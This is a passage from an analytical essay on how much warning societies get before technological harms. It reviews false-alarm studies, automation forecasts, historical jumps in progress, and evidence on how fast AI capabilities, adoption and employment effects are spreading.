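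A historian who studies only the 100 disruptions will find that people gave warning of nine out of ten, but will miss that three out of four warnings were false. A warning is still a useful advance signal, because it raises the chance of disruption from 10% to 25%, while the absence of one lowers it to 1.6%.

The result depends heavily on the 30%, which can't be estimated from a history of disasters. If people warned about 90% of harmless technologies, a warning would leave the chance at 10%. If they warned about only 5%, a warning would raise the chance to 67%.

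A second, equally good warning would raise the chance from 25% to 50%, but only if it were independent of the first. If ten newspapers repeat one professor's forecast, the chance stays at 25%.

A 25% chance of harm can be enough to act on. A precaution that reliably prevents the harm is then worth taking if the harm would cost more than four times as much as the precaution. Governments that follow this rule will waste their money three times out of four and still come out ahead. The high rate of false warnings therefore doesn't justify ignoring them, though it does favor precautions that are cheap or easy to undo.

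### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precautionary regulation have published many lists of scares they consider unfounded. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, gathered 88 alleged false alarms from this literature and interviews with experts. They checked each case against scientific reviews, starting with those by international bodies such as the World Health Organization. If there were none, they turned to national agencies and then to journals.

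A case counted as a "regulatory false positive" if an authority suspected a risk and took measures to reduce it, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose that risk. Only four of the 88 cases in Hansen and Tickner's list met both conditions. The table shows how all 88 divide.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, which damaged mountain forests in the eastern United States |
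| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Long-term use of mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power, where critics left out radioactive waste |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat, which can form carcinogens but prevent botulism |
| False positive | 4 | Swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and a corn disease |

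Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, and that fear of them should not stop governments from taking precautions.

In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) thought the test was an excellent idea but argued that the study's criteria largely produced the result. He objected that the study treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as if they were true values, and counted the lack of a known safe level of exposure as a reason to call a risk real. Even a nonexistent risk can count as real under such criteria, which would explain why there seemed to be so few false alarms.

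Cox is probably right that the figure of four is too low. The definition requires strong evidence that something is harmless, and such evidence is rare. Hansen and Tickner themselves report that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. The definition also excludes the vaccine scare because no government restricted the vaccine, even though parents who refused it for their children were responding to a false alarm. Some of the verdicts are also oddly doubtful about real dangers, such as mad cow disease, which the list classes as uncertain even though people have died from its human form.

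The study classified 32 cases as either real or false, and four of them, or one in eight, were false. If the 32 uncertain cases also proved harmless, the share would be 36 out of 64, or more than half. The evidence is compatible with either figure. The cases are also far from a random sample, since each was listed because somebody had already called it a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published their categories so that others could try.

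### Swine flu in 1976

The swine flu case shows how reasonable a false alarm can look at the time. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu strain, and one died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918–1919 pandemic, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. Scientists believed that new strains typically appeared at low levels late in one flu season and returned as an epidemic in the next. No new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic.

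Health officials also remembered the pandemic of 1957, when most of the vaccine had come too late. On their advice, President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the entire population. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. Officials suspended the programme in December after reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, including six deaths. The disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among unvaccinated people.

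Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was obviously wrong, even with hindsight. That seems fair about making the vaccine, but less so about starting to inject it. One advisory committee member had suggested producing the vaccine and stockpiling it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Some experts later said that the committee's leading figures had privately rejected this because distribution would take too long. That was a legitimate worry, given the warning-time inequality. But two studies available before the programme started had suggested that the virus was mild. In the British one, researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and four developed minor symptoms. Six people are too few to rule out a pandemic, but the result was a reason to reconsider stockpiling.

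### Which health warnings proved true

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University took 31 health warnings that had become public controversies in the United States between 1948 and 1971, on subjects such as fluoridation, birth control pills and nuclear weapons testing, and checked which had proved true 30 to 50 years later. This was a better starting point because the cases came from a list that another researcher, Edward Lawless, had published in 1977, so Mazur's own view of how each case ended did not determine which ones he included.

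*True Warnings and False Alarms*, Resources' review of Mazur's book, reports that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were mistaken. Warnings that became national controversies were therefore right a little more than half the time, much better than the 25% in the example above. But Lawless had selected the 31 warnings from those that attracted attention, and many weaker claims presumably never did.

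Mazur then looked for features that could have helped an observer tell true warnings from false ones at the outset. The most useful was the source. Warnings from scientists doing normal research at a recognised institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizens' groups. Warnings were also less likely to be true if the news was already full of other health scares. The amount and tone of the coverage made no difference, and warnings that journalists or campaigners had hyped were true about as often as the others.

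The finding about isolated warnings fits the point about independence, because a scare that follows several others may owe more to the public mood than to new evidence. Mazur's rules give only rough odds. He found them by sorting 31 cases whose outcomes he knew, and patterns found this way often weaken in new cases. The rules would also have failed in some important cases. Rachel Carson, whose *Silent Spring* warned about the pesticide DDT, wrote as a journalist and a citizen, soon after several other public alarms. Lucy Deane, who reported the danger of asbestos dust in 1898, was a government official.

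Specialists can disagree about whether a warning was true even decades later. Resources describes the alarm over herbicide-treated cranberries as false, while Hansen and Tickner classify it as undecided, so it is hardly surprising that people disagreed about such warnings when they first heard them.

### Forecasts of mass unemployment

Warnings that machines will put large numbers of people out of work have a worse record than these health warnings, at least on timing. In March 1964 a group of American academics and activists sent President Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. They argued that computers combined with self-regulating machines would soon produce so much with so little labour that a job could no longer be the normal way to earn an income. US unemployment averaged 5.7% in 1963 and then fell almost every year, to 3.5% in 1969.

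In 1966, a national commission that Johnson set up to study the question reported that technology eliminates particular jobs but that overall unemployment depends mainly on total demand in the economy. A large tax cut and then spending on the Vietnam War increased demand in the 1960s, and unemployment was low, which gives this view some support. Low unemployment doesn't show that machines displaced nobody, however. The commission expected some workers to lose out, and recommended public jobs for people who could not find others.

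In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, "perhaps over the next decade or two". With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as fully automatable or not. They trained a statistical model on those labels and used it to rate 702 occupations from descriptions of the skills each required. They counted an occupation as high risk if the model put its probability of automation above 70%.

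By 2024 the United States had about 20 million more jobs than in 2013, and unemployment had fallen from 7.4% to about 4%. This is weak evidence against Frey and Osborne's claim, because they estimated which jobs machines could do, not how many people would lose their jobs, and their two-decade window does not end until 2033. It is stronger evidence against reading their 47% figure as a forecast of unemployment, as many people did. The estimate also depended on the method. In 2016 the economists Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn looked at the tasks that individual workers reported doing, since two people with the same job title may do different work, and put the share of American jobs at high risk at 9%.

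Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, made a forecast that was much easier to check. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Programs have since become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals have kept hiring radiologists. *The New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

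If medical schools had taken Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, the shortage of radiologists would now be worse. Because training takes many years, a forecast that is right about the direction but ten years early can still do harm. Hinton mistook a program's success at one task, which is a signal from the first stage of a technology's spread, for evidence about the last stage, when employers reorganise the work. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to other doctors, decide which scans a patient needs and carry out procedures.

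These cases don't prove that the next warning of mass unemployment will be false. A prediction in 1790 that the power loom would ruin hand weavers would have seemed wrong for more than thirty years before it came true. But the useful warnings in the telephone industry specified a city and a year. A forecast with no date can never be proved wrong, and one whose date keeps moving does little to help workers decide when to leave a trade.

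### Whether AI will have a fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people should not expect a clear sign that AI is about to match the full range of human abilities. He started with an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who each sat with two people whom the experimenters had told to ignore it.

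Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm matters less as evidence of a fire than as a signal that it is socially acceptable to react. Smoke is better evidence, but once the bell rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He saw no event in AI that would have this effect. He expected each advance to impress some experts and leave others unmoved, and this disagreement to last almost until the end.

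He also argued that even the people closest to a breakthrough may not see it coming. Wilbur Wright said that in 1901 he had told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi thought a nuclear chain reaction was only a remote possibility, and three years later he ran the first one.

These examples were selected in the same way as the histories of disaster. People remember Wright's remark because he then flew, while nobody collects the remarks of inventors who correctly said something was fifty years away. The examples show that a breakthrough can come soon after an expert doubts it, but not how often this happens. Fermi's doubts were also less reassuring than they sound. When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by "remote", Fermi said about 10%, and Rabi answered that this was not remote if people might die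 of it.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She agreed that people in groups may hold back for fear of looking silly, but she doubted that they need an alarm to act, since people act on many large risks without one as evidence grows and worry becomes more respectable. The ozone negotiations partly support her, since the first treaty came before the ozone hole was public knowledge, though the cuts came afterward.

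Yudkowsky's claim is about agreement, so it could be true even if there were plenty of evidence for anyone willing to look. Grace's answer is reassuring only if opinion has enough time to shift gradually. Whether it will have that time is the main point of disagreement for the argument about speed.

### How often progress jumps

A technology that improves in sudden jumps may give no notice at all. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until 2020, measured how often this had happened. The researchers collected 38 historical trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and expressed each jump as the number of years by which it ran ahead of the earlier trend:

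jump = (new value − last value) / past yearly progress − years since the last value

If a measure had been rising by 2 a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress at the earlier rate in those five years, which is a jump of 95 years.

Of the 38 trends, 20 contained at least one jump equal to more than ten years' progress. Twelve, or 32%, contained a jump of more than a century's progress that was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the past. Ten events caused all of these larger jumps, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons. The researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat 32% as a rough upper limit for similar trends.

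The share of technologies that gave no usable notice of harm is probably lower still, because people can sometimes predict a jump in a measurement. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the intercontinental missile as an example. Rocket speeds were rising more quickly than aircraft speeds, and a rocket has to reach a very high speed to cross an ocean at all. Anyone following rocket speeds could have foreseen that the record for delivering a weapon across the Atlantic would jump as soon as a rocket had the range. Similarly, aircraft had been outpacing ships for years before the first non-stop transatlantic flight, but this did not affect the crossing record until an aircraft could fly far enough.

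In both cases, observers were surprised because they tracked only the overall record, which doesn't show the new technology until it passes the threshold. They could have seen it approaching by tracking the technology itself. Nuclear weapons are a harder case. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from around 0.5 to 2 times the power of TNT, and in 1945 they jumped to about 4,500 times. No one could have predicted this from the record of explosives. Physicists had public evidence from 1939 that a bomb might be possible. But Grace notes that by the time they understood this, building one was already worth a huge effort, so there was no long period in which the idea was known but not yet practical.

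Most of the ten events also did little damage to anyone. The list includes an Egyptian pyramid, a bridge in New York and an enormous steamship that ran at a loss. Two of the trends, chess ratings and image recognition accuracy, came from AI, and neither contained a jump of even ten years' progress. Two trends are too few to support a general claim about AI, and the image recognition record covered only three years of competition results.

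A jump can also signal that the rate of progress is changing. Fifteen of the trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 jump in superconductors, for example, the highest temperature at which a material could conduct without resistance rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.4. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds up, an observer who has missed one jump should expect the next advances to come faster, and should stop using the old trend to estimate how much time remains.

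## How fast AI spreads and which delays it shortens

For most of the past two centuries, people in most countries could watch a new technology at work abroad for decades before it reached them. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn found in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) that countries adopted the 15 technologies they studied an average of 45 years after invention. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) put the average at 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), written for the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), added mobile networks and clean energy and found an average of 41 years for 31 technologies.

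These delays gave late countries the same kind of warning that seed merchants had in late corn areas. A government whose country was forty years behind in adopting tractors could see what tractors had done elsewhere.

### What an adoption lag measures

An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. Good records of the first use are rare, so economists infer the date from how use grew afterwards. In simplified form, they fit this curve for each country:

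ln(use) = a + b × t + c × ln(t − invention year − lag)

Here t is the calendar year. The last term grows quickly just after the technology arrives and slowly later. The logarithm rises by 0.69 between the first year and the second, but by only 0.02 between the forty-first and the forty-second. If use is still climbing steeply, the technology probably arrived recently, and the bend in the curve gives an estimate of when. The constant a largely reflects how heavily the country uses the technology after it arrives.

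The lag does not measure what happens after a technology arrives. The first automatic telephone exchange opened in the United States, so the American lag was zero, but the last American exchange became automatic 86 years later. Comin and Mestieri found that over two centuries poor countries came closer to rich ones in how soon they got new technologies, but fell further behind in how much they used them. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones.

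### How far the lags have fallen

The table gives some of Fink and colleagues' estimates.

| Technology | Invented | Average lag (years) | One country in ten took longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 92 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 71 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 66 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 65 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 38 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 17 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 9 |
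| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 | 10 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 3 |

Fink and colleagues say the lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The 15-year figure is puzzling, because the only technologies in their data invented after 2000 are 3G and 4G, with lags of 7 and 2 years. It is closer to the average for all the technologies invented since 1950, which is about 17 years.

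The time technologies take to reach new countries has fallen, but probably by less than it appears. The average leaves out countries that don't yet have a technology, so it misses the longest delays for recent inventions. A technology invented in 2009, for example, cannot yet have taken forty years to reach any country. For mobile networks, the data count people who live within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. Fink and colleagues also dropped 43% of their estimates as implausible or imprecise.

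How fast a technology spreads depends heavily on what kind of technology it is. According to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), the telegraph and the car took around four decades to reach countries around the world, while ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022. ChatGPT needed no new network, since people could reach it over the internet on devices they already owned. By contrast, genetically modified crops still take an average of 16.5 years to go from discovery to regulatory approval.

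For AI chatbots the adoption lag is therefore close to zero, so no country can learn from another that got them decades earlier. Within countries and industries, light users may still get some warning by watching heavy users. How much warning they get depends on the delays before and after the chatbots arrive.

### Growth of capability

METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can do. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the model's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, which does not mean it can work reliably for an hour.

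METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

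METR's January figures imply that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic give a doubling time of about four months.

This difference changes estimates of how much time is left. Going from a 12-hour horizon to a working month of about 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings. Counting from February 2026, models would reach that length in about 11 months if the horizon doubles every 89 days, 15 months if it doubles every four months, and 27 months if it doubles every seven. MacAskill and Moorhouse had the seven-month figure available when they wrote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025) that simple extrapolation pointed to month-long tasks within three to six years.

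The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Since then it has risen by roughly 15 points a year without speeding up much further.

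The power loom is a rough historical comparison. Between 1803 and 1860, the speed of its shuttle doubled about every 23 years. Shuttle speed and AI task length are different quantities, so the ratio of their doubling times isn't meaningful, but weavers had far longer to watch the loom improve than workers have with AI.

The main doubt is whether test results show how well AI can do real work. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, cites their example of the American bar exam. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates, but the exam rewards memorised knowledge, which language models are good at, and leaves out much of what lawyers do. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is a general problem, because the tasks that are easiest to test are the least like professional work. A 50% success rate is also far too low for many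 jobs. As models reach top scores on the harder tests, their progress becomes more difficult to track.

### Access

A capable model has little effect on people who can't afford it. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the price of a fixed level of ability falls roughly tenfold a year, halving about every three and a half months. In their comparison, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (the word fragments companies use to measure text) in late 2022. By March 2025, a faster model with a better score on a broad test of knowledge cost about $0.04.

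Solar panels are a well-known example of falling prices. Their price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, halving about every six years. A firm that can't afford to automate a task with software one year may find it very cheap the next.

However, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people tend to use models close to the best available, and the price of last year's capability is a poor guide to what those models cost. Harder tasks can also use many more tokens, so the cost of a finished job may fall more slowly than the price of a token.

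Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, provide another measure of access. In September 2026 Xiaomi reported that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on an index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. The leading closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. To work out how many months open models are behind, one would need to know when a closed model first scored 46 on the same version of the index, which Artificial Analysis had revised in September.

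Even sceptics of rapid change agree that the delay in access has largely gone. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) recall that when people came to the internet in the 1990s, the price of a computer put them off at first, and they often practised at work or at a friend's house before buying one. Connections were slow and there were few websites, so they learned gradually as the service improved. With AI, people get access to new abilities all at once. Narayanan and Kapoor say they first dismissed the feeling that AI was arriving unusually fast as a bias, then decided that losing this delay was a real reason for it. They still think the loss has made diffusion only slightly faster.

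### Uptake

ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that this was years faster than Instagram or Netflix and concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to such comparisons. A social network is of little use until a user's friends join, Spotify at first required an invitation, and Netflix began with a small catalogue and a subscription fee. The game Pokémon Go and the social network Threads grew about as fast as ChatGPT or faster, but Threads then fell short of expectations. Two months is also too short for anyone to have changed how they work.

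They add that ChatGPT had apparently reached only 200 million users a year later. But Fink and colleagues put its audience at roughly 500 million a month by mid-2023. The two counts probably measure different things, such as regular users and website visitors, so growth rates estimated from user totals are unreliable unless the totals come from the same series.

A better measure combines the number of users with how much they use the technology. The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming surveyed Americans in August 2024 and found that 40% of adults used generative AI, within two years of it reaching a mass market. Personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But according to the figures Second Thoughts quotes, AI assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, enough to raise labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. The comparison with computers is also unequal, because computers were expensive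 and many people could try a chatbot for free.

Use can be shallow even among enthusiasts. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI added models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose them on a given day. A model switcher introduced with GPT-5 then greatly increased their use. The example supports the claim that people with access to a technology may not use it, but it also shows that a company can quickly change its users' habits when the only obstacle is having to select an option from a menu.

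The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on an unchanged Census Bureau question, according to figures cited in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. The logit of the share rose by 0.25, a rate of 0.38 a year. If every firm eventually adopts AI and the logit keeps rising at that rate, the takeover time is about 12 years. Rounding in the two percentages alone means it could be anywhere from 9 to 16 years.

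On this estimate, AI is spreading among firms more than twice as fast as electric drive spread through American factories, and about as fast as electric cars are spreading in the United States. That is remarkably fast for a change in how businesses operate, but much slower than the two months in the ChatGPT chart. The Census figure may overstate AI use, because a firm counts as a user however little it does with AI, or understate it, because managers may not know how much their staff use it.

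### Reorganisation of work

A firm can buy a tool in an afternoon but may need years to change its business to make good use of it. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey published in August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents (systems that carry out several steps of a task by themselves), up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

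Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise correspondingly. Yet software should be among the easiest places to see faster results, since AI models write code well and companies can release a program without building anything physical.

Electric motors had little effect on factory output until owners redesigned the building around them. A survey of American manufacturers in 1905 would also have found many owners using electricity and few whose profits had changed much. The McKinsey result is what one would expect if AI were following the same path, but equally if the tools were not very useful. Managers may also misjudge why profits changed, and a firm whose rivals have all bought the same tool may cut its prices instead of earning more.

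The four measures together suggest that AI has shortened the early delays much more than the last one. People have long argued about whether this will continue.

### The case that AI will compress decades into years

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI is more likely than not to bring at least a century's worth of technological progress within a decade. They illustrate this by imagining the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years. The first nuclear bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of fission, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

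Their argument begins with growth in the labour available for research. Running a model of a given ability gets about ten times cheaper each year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold, so companies can run about 25 times as many copies as the year before. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. This comparison matters only once AI can do nearly all the thinking that researchers do, because copies of a weak model would add little.

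They think AI is fairly likely to match the best human researchers within one or two decades, but acknowledge that test scores don't prove this, because real research involves choosing questions and waiting for experiments. More recent evidence is mixed. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, but its own models made the ratings. In a study published in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

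Growth then continues after AI has caught up. In the cautious scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year for ten years, or about ten-million-fold in total. This growth doesn't require AI to speed up its own improvement. Such a feedback loop would sustain itself only if each doubling of research effort repeatedly led to at least a doubling of software performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the odds of a self-sustaining loop at about even.

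They then estimate that a century of progress in a decade needs about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade. This allows for discoveries getting harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and for researchers often duplicating one another's work when they work at the same time. They round the figure up to 1,000 and multiply by ten because experiments and equipment will slow research. The result, 10,000, is still only a thousandth of the growth in their cautious scenario.

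The factor of ten is the weakest number in this calculation. If a drug trial has to last three years, a million extra researchers can design a better trial but can't make the patients respond sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could get more from each experiment, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They also point out that overall progress is an average across fields, so fast progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow progress in medicine.

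That last reply supports their conclusion about progress more than one about warning. A century's worth of mathematics in a decade would count towards the average without necessarily putting anybody out of work. They expect physical production to speed up later, once AI can control capable robots that help build more robots and factories, but they think this would start relatively gradually because people would have to build the first robots.

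The last premise is that human institutions don't speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to technology advancing at its normal pace while everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers might help, but people would still have to understand the advice, and legislatures would still meet on fixed dates. In the warning-time inequality, warning time shrinks about tenfold and response time shrinks much less.

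The compression argument covers how soon new technologies appear, but not how long they then take to cause harm. A weapon may cause harm immediately, because one government or group can use it without anyone else adopting it. An occupation disappears only after organisations adopt the technology and reorganise their work. The argument is therefore much stronger for weapons than for lost occupations.

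### The case that AI will spread like other technologies

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that a long chain of causes connects a better model to its effects on society. People can intervene at many points along the chain. In their *Guide*, they expect these effects to come slowly even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so they think the pace of capability growth matters less than most people suppose.

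One reply is that the early stages don't determine the later ones. *ai is not normal technology*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The objection is logically sound, because the start of a logistic curve is gradual whatever happens later. The claim about deployment also has exceptions, because a powerful system can do damage inside the company testing it.

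Another premise is that AI has to learn from use, as self-driving cars did. AlphaZero, a program that practised against itself, took only about three hours to surpass every human at chess. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many jobs to resemble driving more than chess, since much of what a company knows is secret or was never written down. Second Thoughts suggests that believers in rapid progress might answer that coding is closer to chess, because a computer can check much of the work. They might add that a model that becomes excellent at coding may acquire general skills that carry over to other jobs.

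Safety concerns also delay adoption. Hospitals used a tool from the company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in practice it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alerts. After failures like this, hospitals have good reason to wait for a track record, which takes time to build. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are clear.

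Competition may speed up adoption. If cautious organisations take twenty years to adopt AI, quicker ones may win their customers in five, as Uber did to taxi companies by disregarding taxi rules. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that liability, regulation and customers' fear of errors also slow the quicker organisations. This seems right for hospitals and airlines, but less so for translation or advertising, where mistakes seldom injure anyone.

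The original essay also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interest. The prediction about persuasion now looks doubtful. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This does not directly refute the prediction, because donors may not see giving as against their interest. The case for slow diffusion also does not depend on the prediction, since Narayanan and Kapoor say that their case would hold even if there were new breakthroughs.

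If no advance in capability counts against the thesis, only evidence about use and its effects can test it, and that evidence comes late. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to develop their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early warning system that would report when agents become capable enough to transform work in a particular field. They think crossing that threshold is necessary for a large effect but not always sufficient, so the warning would be a signal from the first stage of the process.

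They also caution that social effects are harder to predict than technical ones. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, published predictions that they call eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects. For anyone who wants usable warning, this is as much of a problem as speed, because a forecaster may know years ahead what AI will be able to do and still not know which harm to prepare for.

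### Whether AI can remove the obstacles to its own use

Both sides agree that models are improving quickly, that almost anyone can access them and that organisations change slowly. They disagree about whether better AI will make organisations change faster. Narayanan and Kapoor say it won't, because the limits lie outside the technology and "cannot be overcome simply by having AI go off and improve" its own design. The financial firm Citadel Securities made a similar argument in early 2026. According to Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), it accused commentators of assuming that because AI can help improve itself, the economy will also adopt it at a compounding rate.

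Second Thoughts considers the reply that AI may be uniquely flexible. Factory owners had to rearrange their machines to suit the electric motor, but an AI system might adapt to the job as it is. How plausible this is depends on the obstacle.

| Obstacle | What better AI could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Staff don't know how to use the tool | Explain itself, or take over the whole task | Managers have to decide whether to trust it |
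| Nobody has written the procedures down | Observe the work and ask questions | Staff may not want to train their replacement |
| Old computer systems don't fit together | Write the connecting software | Somebody has to answer for failures |
| The law requires approval | Prepare the evidence and the application | The regulator still decides |
| Safety takes years to establish | Design more informative trials | Some effects take years to appear |

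The obstacles in the upper rows are mostly work, and AI can do more of that work as it improves. Those in the lower rows are permissions and waiting periods. If most of an industry's delay comes from the upper rows, the history of electrification is a poor guide to how quickly it will adopt AI. A law firm and a nuclear power station that buy the same model on the same day could therefore reorganise decades apart.

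The software figures show how much depends on the remaining work. Suppose that writing code accounts for 36% of the time needed to produce a release, and that AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, which corresponds to 180% more coding. If the rest takes as long as before, the total time falls from 100 to

36 / 2.8 + 64 = 76.9

and the same people can produce 30% more releases, which is what Demirer, Musolff and Yang observed. Even if coding took no time at all, releases would rise by only 56%. If AI sped up the other 64% by the same factor, they would rise by the full 180%. The 36% is an assumption chosen to fit the result, and programmers may also have used the extra code for other purposes. But the example explains why people can look at the same productivity gain and expect either modest change or an upheaval.

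If AI is starting to remove the obstacles, releases should catch up with coding activity, and firms should take less time to profit from a tool after buying it. So far, neither change is visible in the figures from Demirer, Musolff and Yang or from McKinsey. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, particularly since software faces fewer legal and physical obstacles than most industries. But the evidence covers only the tools of the past few years, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. If they are wrong, they expect to be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong.

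AI could also spread through new firms that avoid the obstacles, much as electric motors brought their large gains mainly in new factories. A firm organised around AI from the start has no old procedures to rewrite or staff to persuade, and it needs far less money than a factory. If change comes this way, surveys of established firms will give poor warning, because their employees might see little reorganisation at work until customers began to leave.

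## Early signals in employment since 2022

When American telephone exchanges became automatic, the companies stopped hiring most of the young women who would have become operators. Economists looking for early effects of AI on employment have also found their clearest candidate among young workers, those in their early twenties, but they disagree about how much of the change AI has caused.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

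The best-known evidence comes from the records of ADP, a payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month at firms that stayed in the records from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using ratings of how far a language model could speed up or take over each occupation's tasks. Software development and customer service are highly exposed, while cleaning and construction are not.

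Between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, their young workforce would stand at 110% of its starting level instead of 89%. The shortfall is

1 − 89/110 = 0.19

or 19%. Nearly half of it consists of growth that didn't happen, so the figure does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs.

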